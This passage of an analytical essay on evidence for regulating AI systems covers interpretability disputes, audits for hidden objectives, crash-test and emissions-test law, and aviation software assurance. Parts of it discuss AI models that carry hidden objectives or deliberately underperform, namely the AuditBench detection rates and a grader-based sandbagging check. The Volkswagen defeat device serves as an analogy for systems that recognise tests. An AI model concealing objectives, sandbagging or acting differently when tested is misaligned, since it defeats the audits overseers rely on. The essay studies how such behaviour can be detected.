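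In a peer-reviewed 2023 paper, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), also peer-reviewed. They concluded instead that the network sorts rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and uses the families to narrow down the answer.

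Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. Each team had correctly described a property of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The new explanation implies both properties. Lan and colleagues cite this case as a reason for common standards, since a hospital or regulator reading either of the earlier papers could not have known that it was incomplete.

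The interventions are the most troubling part. Stander and colleagues warned readers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until someone tests them thoroughly, and they tested their own by changing activations. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the families explanation could not be correct, and got results in the same direction. In this case, a successful intervention did little to confirm an explanation, although a failed one would have counted strongly against it.

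Better experiments can't always fix this, because more than one explanation may fit equally well. Suppose a network raises an alarm when exactly one of two sensors is on. It might check whether at least one sensor is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately. Both procedures give the same result in every case, and if the activations contain enough information to support either description, an engineer may be able to find evidence for both. Lan and colleagues cite 2025 research for the claim that explanations of neural networks may often be non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence cannot single one out.

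When several explanations fit the evidence, how much that matters to a regulator depends on the claim. If the CV scorer relies on applicants' sex under all of them, the regulator doesn't need to choose one. If it does so under only some, the company should not be able to submit only the explanations that suit it.

Sparse autoencoders have a more practical version of the problem, because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can produce different features, as Lan and colleagues report. The company's laboratory might find a feature for "applicant is a woman" and the authority's laboratory might not, even though both followed the same written procedure. That would fail the Commission's demand that tests in harmonised standards be reproducible. The company could make the result repeatable by publishing its trained autoencoder, but that wouldn't make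 the result any more likely to be true. A better check is to train several autoencoders and rely only on features that keep appearing.

Another check is to run the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and should contain no concepts to find. Some automated procedures still assign plausible labels to features in such networks. If a method gives equally convincing explanations for the trained network and the random one, the auditor should disregard those explanations.

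### Why absence is harder to prove

Most of these weaknesses have a limited effect on a claim that something is wrong. As with the scanner mark, an authority can confirm the problem with an ordinary test, even if the engineer found it with an unreliable method.

Mechanistic interpretability can support a claim that a model has no hidden objective only if the engineer's list of parts covers all the computation that matters, the method can detect the objective in whatever form the network represents it, and the inputs include some that would activate it. Networks also contain backup routes, so when an engineer suppresses one component, others may take over its work and make it seem unimportant, even though it normally does that work.

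A clean result, where a search finds no hidden objective, is stronger evidence when the search is better at finding them. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds 58 per cent of hidden objectives, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models in that benchmark, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and at that rate a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent. A method that found 95 per cent would lower it to about 0.6 per cent.

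These calculations use detection rates for planted behaviours. Nobody knows the rate for an objective that a frontier model acquired by itself and had some reason to conceal. That rate matters most to the argument, but researchers can't measure it directly until they have a collection of such models.

Anthropic's check for sandbagging in Mythos 5.1 has the same limit, though it didn't use interpretability. A grader model read 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of deliberate underperformance. If the 500 biology transcripts are a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.6 per cent of such transcripts contain sandbagging that the grader would notice. This estimate doesn't cover sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text, which internal evidence would have to catch.

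### Proofs from internal structure

A mathematical proof about a network could in principle avoid the problem of detection rates, because it covers every input, including those nobody tested. Wu and colleagues produced such proofs for the networks that combine rearrangements.

The obvious way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on all 14,400 questions. Wu and colleagues wanted to show that an explanation of the network allows a shorter proof. Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in that explanation, a single run establishes the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in the idealised network. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones on each question. If the margin is 6 and these differences could reduce it by at most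 4, the right answer must still score highest in the real network. If they could reduce it by 7, the program can't guarantee that the network answers that question correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

With this design, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If an engineer misunderstands the network, their idealised version will differ too much from the real one, and the guarantee will weaken or disappear.

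Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and applied the method to each. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, and took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for asking every question. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and the researchers found that many of these did depart from the proposed explanation. The families explanation of Stander and colleagues, converted into a proof in the same way, guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. A cleverer conversion might have done better, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it fits the finding that the explanation left too much unspecified.

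This result gives stronger assurance than anything in the system cards, but it applies to a network with one hidden layer. Other researchers have obtained similar proofs for networks that pick the largest of four numbers or do clock arithmetic. Saving two thirds of the time on 14,400 questions has no practical use by itself. Researchers hope the saving grows with the size of the problem, because asking every question soon becomes impossible. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

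Two obstacles prevent these proofs from being used on a model that a regulator would care about. The proof needs a nearly complete explanation of the network, and nobody has one for a large language model. It also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Such definitions exist for combining rearrangements and for some narrow safety properties, such as a rule that a controller must never open two valves at once. To prove that "the model does not deceive its users", someone would first have to restate it as a claim about inputs and outputs that a computer can check.

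## How product safety law uses performance tests and when it looks inside

Very few products come with a mathematical proof of safety. For ladders, toys and cars, regulators mostly set a required result and a way to measure it, and leave the design to the manufacturer. They have done this for more than fifty years, during which courts have ruled on how good a test must be and at least one manufacturer has designed its products specifically to pass the test.

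### Why the law prefers performance

International trade law favors performance requirements, such as that a ladder must hold 150 kilograms without bending, over design requirements, such as that it must have steel rivets of a certain size. A 1979 code required governments to write product rules "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. The code is in *Multilateral Agreements resulting from the trade negotiations of 1973-1979* (1979), from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article 2.8 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, keeps this duty for mandatory rules in nearly the same words.

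The words "wherever appropriate" allow governments to set some design rules. A WTO teaching text (2017) lists size, shape and design, as well as performance, among the characteristics that product rules cover.

The agreement is mainly about trade. A government can protect its own ladder makers by requiring the rivet they use, whereas a foreign ladder with welded joints can pass a load test on the same terms as a domestic one. A load test also lets a manufacturer switch to carbon fibre without waiting for officials to amend the rule. Its result means the same thing for every ladder, so an inspector can compare ladders that are built very differently.

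The United States goes further for consumer goods. Section 7 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (*15 USC 2056*) limits safety standards to performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions. The original 1972 Act also let the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulate a product's composition, design and construction, and required performance terms only where feasible. Congress removed both provisions in 1981, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

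Congress has since made exceptions. The U.S. Code's *Consumer Product Safety* (2022) chapter has a provision on the sulphur content of drywall, the board builders use for interior walls. Some imported drywall had given off gases that corroded home wiring. Corrosion can take months or years to appear, but a laboratory can measure sulphur quickly, so Congress told the Commission to limit the sulphur content. Congress was willing to regulate a product's contents when they were easy to measure and closely connected to the harm.

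These laws restrict what a rule may demand of a product but leave open how good the test has to be. American carmakers took that question to court in the early 1970s.

### The crash-test dummy in court

A 1966 law required federal car safety standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then adopted a standard requiring new cars, by August 1975, to protect people without their having to do anything, even fasten a seat belt. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of people used lap belts at the time. The standard, which didn't mention airbags, limited the forces that instruments in a dummy could record in several crashes, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour.

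Chrysler, Ford and other companies challenged NHTSA's standard in the Sixth Circuit in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), arguing that only an airbag could meet the limits, so the neutral wording amounted to an airbag requirement. The court saw nothing in the record to contradict them but did not think this made the standard unlawful. It also held that NHTSA could demand technology that manufacturers had not yet finished developing.

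The companies won their argument about the test dummy. NHTSA had defined it by citing a Society of Automotive Engineers document that left too much unspecified. The neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which affected the forces on the head. The chest could vary enough to produce widely different deceleration readings, and the head's construction was also too loosely defined. Two laboratories could therefore build dummies that both met the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. The society's own subcommittee had warned that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

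The court required three things of an objective test. It must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, a rational procedure must be able to demonstrate compliance decisively, and the result must come from measuring instruments, not people's opinions.

An imprecise dummy is a serious problem for a manufacturer that faces penalties if its cars fail. Suppose the highest permitted head reading is 1,000, and readings from different dummies scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 80. A manufacturer that measures 950 has about a one in three chance that the agency's dummy will read more than 1,000. To be 95 per cent sure of passing the agency's test, it would need a reading of about 814 or less, so the imprecision makes the rule stricter than its text by an unintended amount.

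NHTSA had said it would take no action if a car passed the manufacturer's test and failed the agency's, provided the dummies caused the difference in results. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance illusory because the agency would still decide for itself whether the dummies were the cause.

The court struck down the paragraph that specified the dummy. It told NHTSA to write new specifications that would "assure comparable results among testing agencies", and to delay the requirement until manufacturers had been given reasonable time to work with the new specifications. NHTSA specified a more uniform dummy in 1973, but political and legal disputes continued, and the phase-in of compulsory automatic protection did not begin until the 1987 model year.

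### Would two laboratories get the same answer?

That question fairly summarizes what the court demanded. Sparse autoencoders would do badly on it, because two trained on the same network can produce different features.

The case also suggests a remedy. The court quoted with approval NHTSA's point that its duty to use performance terms applied to the car but not to the dummy, so it could specify the dummy's design with "detailed, blueprint-type drawings". A regulator can therefore let companies build a product however they like and still specify in detail how they measure it. For a neural network, it could prescribe the examples, layer, formula and threshold for a probe.

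But a crash-test dummy fits into any car, while engineers have to train a new probe for each AI model. The regulator would have to standardise the method for training probes, and then show that different laboratories can use it on different models and get equally reliable probes.

Agreement between laboratories also doesn't make a result meaningful, because laboratories that all used the same badly designed dummy would all get the same wrong answer. The carmakers had argued that the dummy was a poor guide to what happens to a human body in a crash, and the court expressly left that question open. A later appeals court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), described the ruling as if it had also found that the dummies failed to replicate several human characteristics.

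Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought the majority asked too much. He read "objective" as simply "measurable" and saw no reason why the government alone should have to perfect the test. He thought the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save lives. His objection is strong because cars without the device stayed on sale in the meantime. Who is harmed by the lack of an adequate test depends on the approval system. If companies can sell until a rule stops them, the public bears the risk while engineers improve the test, but if companies need approval first, the delay falls on them and on the people who would have benefited from the product.

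### What a clean test proves

Suppose a company sells forklifts with a camera and a neural network that brakes when a person steps into the way. The company stages 3,000 crossings in a warehouse, and the forklift brakes every time. By the calculation in the first section, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure would raise that upper limit to about 0.16 per cent.

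Whether 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how often people step in front of forklifts. If it happens 200,000 times a year across all the company's customers, the result is compatible with up to 200 failures a year.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the company staged ten scenes 300 times each, and the network always responds the same way to the same scene, the company has in effect run ten trials. Zero failures in ten trials leaves an upper limit of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. The number of trials in a test report can therefore be very misleading unless the report also describes how much they varied.

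Even 3,000 varied trials support a conclusion only about conditions like those tested. If 1 per cent of real crossings happen in dim light, which the company never tried, the forklift could fail in all of them, and the upper limit on its overall failure rate would rise from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from dim light, so further trials in good light would hardly reduce it.

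Examining the network could help the company find such gaps, as it did with the scanner mark. If engineers found that the network responds mainly to the reflective vests that everyone wore in the trials, they could send mannequins across without vests and count the failures.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

None of these calculations works if the product behaves differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars, including nearly half a million in the United States, with software that could make them run differently during a test.

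In an official laboratory emissions test, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. Few real journeys look like that, so software can detect a test. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that software in Volkswagen diesel cars did this using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

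More laboratory tests of the usual kind would not have exposed this, because a car that detects the test passes every time, just as a clean car does. Passing therefore provides no evidence about which of the two the regulator has, however many times the car passes.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, gathered the evidence by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads.

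These measurements revealed a problem but did not identify the cause. It could have been a faulty part or driving conditions that the engineers had not expected, and the BMW's results on hills made the second explanation easier to believe. Volkswagen offered explanations of this kind and recalled the American cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested repaired cars on the road and in special laboratory cycles, and found that emissions were still too high. It and the EPA then declined to approve the 2016 models until the company could explain the results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

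Outsiders later confirmed how the software worked by reading it. For *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and colleagues extracted the program from the cars' engine computers and found that it checked whether the distance travelled since the engine started stayed between two curves that matched an official test. If the distance fell outside the curves, the program treated the drive as an ordinary journey.

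### Better tests or a look inside?

A 2007 EU regulation had already banned "defeat devices". It defined them by their design, as parts that sense conditions such as speed or temperature and respond by making emission controls less effective in normal driving. But approval still depended on a laboratory test, which was badly suited to finding these devices.

The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, after its own scientists measured high emissions outside the laboratory. Rules adopted in 2016 made the road test part of approval. From September 2017, new models driven in real traffic could emit no more than 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. For a diesel car, this meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Later rules reduced this allowance.

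The 2016 rules also required manufacturers to give the approval authority a confidential description of each emission control strategy, including what it changes and under what conditions it operates. Another regulation, which has applied since September 2020, gives authorities and their testing bodies access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work.

The EU chose both remedies, which serve different purposes. The road test detects excessive pollution whatever the cause, so officials don't need to suspect cheating or understand the engine. Manufacturers would also find it much harder to write software that recognises a drive through ordinary traffic. If a regulator could have only one remedy, the road test would be the better choice, since road testing exposed Volkswagen.

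But a road test also covers only limited conditions. Volkswagen repaired some of its European cars with new software that still reduced exhaust cleaning when the air was colder than 15 °C or warmer than 33 °C, or when the car was more than 1,000 metres above sea level. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this software was a defeat device too, because Europeans often drive in such temperatures. A test on a mild day near sea level would have missed the reduction, but an official who had read a description of the software would have known to repeat the test at 10 °C.

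Disclosure is weak protection unless somebody can check it against the program or the car's behaviour. American rules required manufacturers to list any software that changed how the emission controls worked, but Volkswagen left its own off the list.

Inspecting the software also helped establish what kind of breach had occurred. High emissions on the road might justify a recall, but a defeat device is by definition a feature of the design, so the authorities had to know what the software did and when. Engineers could read the relevant condition in the code because other engineers had written it. Such a condition is harder to find in an AI model that recognises tests, because no one wrote it explicitly.

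### The Machinery Regulation's exception for machine learning

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), explicitly distinguishes between technologies. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products from chainsaws to industrial robots. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but they must use a notified body for the products listed in Annex I, Part A. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises this list as six categories with a higher risk factor.

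Four of them are ordinary types of product, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. If our forklift counts as one of these machines, the notified body has to assess its braking system but not the rest of the truck.

The effect is clearest for devices that detect people. A light curtain stops a machine when somebody interrupts a row of light beams. It appears in Part B of the list, so its manufacturer may assess it without a notified body if the device meets harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A camera trained to recognise people can do the same job, but if its behaviour counts as self-evolving, its manufacturer must use a notified body even if the camera meets every available standard.

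The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it isn't entirely clear which systems count. A network that keeps learning in the customer's warehouse surely does. But most companies train a network, freeze it and then sell it. Intertek (2025) says these networks should also count because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the wider reading.

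The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which is an odd way to describe a network that no longer changes. But freezing a network does not make it easier to understand, so the wider reading better fits the regulation's purpose. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats the rules on self-evolving behaviour as a central feature of the regulation, so it is unfortunate that they depend on an undefined term.

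### Reasons for and against the exception

A recital justifies the outside assessment by citing these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. Under the regulation's general criteria, a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risk. Both conditions currently fit machine-learned safety functions well. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a July 2026 article from a French occupational safety body, notes that no harmonised machinery standards yet deal with AI.

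There is a further reason to look inside a system that keeps learning after sale. The forklift that passed 3,000 trials in March may have a different network by September, so the trials may no longer apply to it. The regulation partly deals with this by forbidding changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A notified body can check whether the manufacturer has a credible way to prevent such changes.

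However, the exception burdens one technology and not another that does the same job. A detector with hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-written code may be nearly as hard to understand as a neural network, yet its manufacturer may be able to avoid outside assessment. The extra cost could also lead companies to choose the older device when the one that uses machine learning is safer. For example, a light curtain protects a fixed line, so it is of little use on a moving forklift. A camera there might detect a person crouching behind a box.

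The exception is still easier to defend than a ban or a design rule. It affects who examines the evidence, and it doesn't require manufacturers to submit an analysis of their networks' internals. The Commission can also end it by moving a category from Part A to Part B, so manufacturers could regain the option of self-assessment once good standards exist and engineers agree on how to assess the risk.

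### What an authority could see inside a machine

The regulation lets national authorities obtain the source code or programming logic in the technical file, on a reasoned request, if they need it to check compliance. Unlike the AI Act, it does not require them to exhaust other methods first.

But the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A neural network's weights meet neither condition. An authority might argue that the weights are part of the "programming logic", which the regulation doesn't define, but a manufacturer could reasonably disagree. The drafters had conventional software in mind when they wrote this rule about looking inside products, and it is poorly suited to the systems they singled out as opaque.

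The rules on records may be more useful. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. A log could show whether the forklift's network detected a person before a collision, but if the network didn't, the log might not show why.

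*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, uses a similar forklift as an example. The truck fails to brake for the driver's colleague, and no record lets the driver or a safety representative find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The new recording duty will only partly solve this. Its stated purpose is solely to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives the driver no right to see the data.

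Their main complaint is about the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission will instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a further act, which must apply by 2 August 2028. This makes the system simpler for manufacturers because, according to EUROGIP, they should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

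The Omnibus did not postpone the Machinery Regulation, so from January 2027 notified bodies will have to assess machine-learned safety components against general requirements, such as the rule that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The detailed requirements on matters such as training data and accuracy may not arrive until August 2028. That would leave a gap of about eighteen months, which Ståhl and Romani call a limbo. In the meantime manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, but most of those are still drafts, and the two officials object that a standard cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

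"Limbo" is a little strong, because an outside body will at least examine these components, which is more than the AI Act requires for a CV scorer. But there is no standard for testing a learned detector, so one notified body might accept 3,000 staged crossings while another demands trials in dim light and with people who aren't wearing reflective vests. The same product could pass with the first body and fail with the second without either breaking a rule.

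## How safety-critical software rules admitted evidence about internal structure

Unlike the notified bodies that will assess learned braking systems, aviation authorities have had a standard since the early 1980s, though it covers only ordinary software. The authorities expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the calculation used for the forklift, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight with one aircraft. The standard has therefore long required evidence about what is inside the program and how engineers wrote it, as well as tests.

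### From requirements to code

The current standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text. In its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A company may propose another route, but if it chooses the standard, it must follow it in full. Harmonised standards have a similar position in the EU.

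How much evidence a company needs depends on the software's level, which comes from a safety assessment of the whole system. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Levels B, C and D are for software whose failure could have progressively milder consequences.

Suppose a company writes Level A software for thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. One requirement is that the reversers open only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground. The code expresses this as the decision "A and (B or C)". The company must be able to trace the requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement.

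Engineers then write tests from the requirement, not from the code. If the programmers forgot a requirement, there is no code for it, so tests based on the code would never reveal the omission (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*).

### What the strictest coverage measure shows

After running the tests, engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. The requirements get stricter from Level C to Level A. At all three levels, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires engineers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote about the previous edition, DO-178B,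 but these measures are still in force.

For the thrust reversers, four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, and the outcome changes, so the lever matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels.

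Testing every combination would take only eight tests, but the number doubles with each added condition. For *n* conditions it is 2^*n*, while MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in the software of five airborne units, more than 80 per cent of about 20,000 decisions had a single condition, but two had at least 36. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

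MC/DC does not show that the decision is right. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". All four tests would still give the expected results, and they would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. But a faulty sensor on the right wheels could open the reversers in flight with the lever untouched. A fifth test, with the lever untouched and the right wheels down, would catch the mistake. An engineer who worked from the requirement would probably have written that test anyway, but MC/DC coverage would be full without it.

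Structural coverage is more useful when it reveals code that the tests never run. Either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. In the last two cases, the program may be able to do something that nobody asked for. Tests based on requirements are bad at finding such unintended functions, which is partly why structural coverage was added to the standard. An auditor who searches a neural network for a hidden objective has a similar problem, but lacks the complete list of parts that a programmer starts with.

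None of this helps if the requirement itself is wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The record on faulty code is much better. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, no fatalities had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Coverage is only one of many practices behind that record. Projects that follow the process can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

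### How a proof can replace a test

Structural coverage makes sense for software that engineers test by running it. Some companies wanted to prove properties of their code mathematically instead, and DO-178C allows this through DO-333, its supplement on formal methods. According to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, the supplements add, modify or delete parts of the core standard for specific technologies. Others cover model-based development and object-oriented programming. A company needs a supplement only if it uses the technique it covers, and the FAA does not accept a supplement without the core standard.

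A formal method combines a mathematically precise description of the software with an analysis that covers every case the description allows. A company might try to prove that the thrust reversers stay closed for every combination of inputs in which the lever is untouched. Attempting that proof would expose the misplaced brackets. With three yes-or-no inputs, eight tests would also cover every combination, but a proof can cover a range of speeds or temperatures too large to test.

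The applicant must justify the method before relying on its results. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out the conditions while the supplement was still a draft:

- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning.
- The analysis must be sound, which means that it never declares a property true when it may be false.
- The applicant must describe and justify every assumption. If a proof assumes that a sensor reports speeds between 0 and 500 knots, for example, someone has to establish that it does.

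Reviewers must also check that the formal statement captures what the original requirement meant. If engineers prove a property of the source code, they must show that it still holds for the compiled code that the aircraft's computer runs.

A proof doesn't run the code, so there is no structural coverage to measure. The drafters worked out what coverage was for and set four other objectives that serve the same purposes, rather than requiring companies to run the tests anyway. The proof must cover each requirement completely. The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output. Engineers must show that outputs don't depend on inputs they shouldn't depend on. They must also look for code that matches no requirement. Moy and Ledinot note that the supplement prescribes review or analysis other than formal analysis for this last task.

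Airbus used proofs instead of some unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It still tested how the pieces worked together. Dassault Aviation experimented with proving that its flight control software would cope with abnormal inputs. The proofs covered a few hundred properties that engineers had previously justified by hand because testing them would have been costly and inconclusive. One automatic method proved about 85 per cent, and a second method handled the rest.

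But proofs have not replaced testing. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way to check the finished program, since a proof about source code provides little evidence about faults in the hardware or the timing.

In 1992, DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. Airbus began moving the technology from research into its operational teams in 2001, and needed the certification authorities to agree to its use of unit proofs as a departure from the standard. A supplement to the standard made such proofs routine in 2011. A company could therefore use a new kind of evidence long before the standard recognised it, but had to negotiate its use with the authorities.

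### Who checks the tool

An engineer who replaces a test with a proof relies on the program that produced the proof. DO-178C therefore requires companies to qualify tools whose errors could go unnoticed, and a separate document, DO-330, sets out how.

The amount of work and evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what it could do if it were faulty and how heavily the company relies on it. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* lists three cases. A tool that writes part of the flight software could insert an error, so for Level A software it needs qualification level 1, the highest. A tool that only checks software could miss an error but not insert one, so it needs level 5, the lowest. If the company also uses the checking tool's results to drop some other check, the tool needs level 4 for Level A or B software.

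Few companies had qualified formal methods tools when DO-333 appeared. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, by Bush, Bhatt and colleagues, describes a NASA study from 2014 to 2016 that simulated the qualification of two real tool sets because so little experience existed.

Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated a way to reduce the work of qualification. A model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a formal model, is complicated and hard to qualify. But it can output a certificate that records how it reached its result, and a much simpler program can check that certificate. The company would then need to qualify only the simpler program. The same approach could suit the compact proofs about small neural networks described earlier, since nobody would need to trust the software that found the proofs.

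### Why neuron coverage disappointed

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and almost any input passes through all of them. The network stores what it learned in its weights, which are data rather than code. *DeepXplore* (2017) reported that ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks it tested, which performed tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering cars and detecting malware.

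*DeepXplore* introduced a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same ten inputs activated at most 34 per cent of the neurons, and no more than 1.5 per cent in networks that classify photographs. Neuron coverage therefore looked like a much more demanding measure of how thoroughly a network had been tested.

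But the figure depends heavily on the threshold. *DeepXplore* used 0.75 for this comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that coverage fell as the threshold rose. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent coverage. It also says that networks can still fail in unusual cases after tests have covered every neuron.

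Later studies examined whether higher neuron coverage went with better networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, retrained networks on test cases that had raised coverage and on others that had not, and found no significant difference in quality. A search that used the network's gradients also found more failures than one guided by coverage. The failures found by the coverage-guided search were partly of a different kind, however, because retraining on the gradient-based cases did not repair them.

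The results for language models are no better. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on transformer models. Inputs that made a model err added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the test inputs (in 26 of 33 set-ups by one measure of variety and 30 by another), but the researchers call the coverage measures "largely a placebo" for finding errors.

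The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage was weak from the start. A branch in a program exists because a programmer made a decision, so when the tests miss it, an engineer can look up the requirement and work out what is missing. No requirement corresponds to an individual neuron, so if the tests never activate one, the engineer doesn't know which input to try next or what the network should do with it. Neuron coverage is specific to neural networks and measures their internals exactly, but neither property makes it good evidence of safety.

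### Standards for learned components

Outside aviation, the general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition grades software techniques by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, and a company can still use a technique with this mark if it justifies the choice to its assessor, so the entry is not a ban on AI, though people often describe it as one. Its weakness is that it names a technology without specifying what evidence would make that technology acceptable.

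ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is more useful to such a company. It describes risks and available methods for cases where AI performs a safety function, where conventional safety functions protect against AI-controlled equipment, and where engineers use AI to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its three-part successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC intends the guidance to cover all AI technologies unless otherwise specified, with particular details on machine learning. The part with examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

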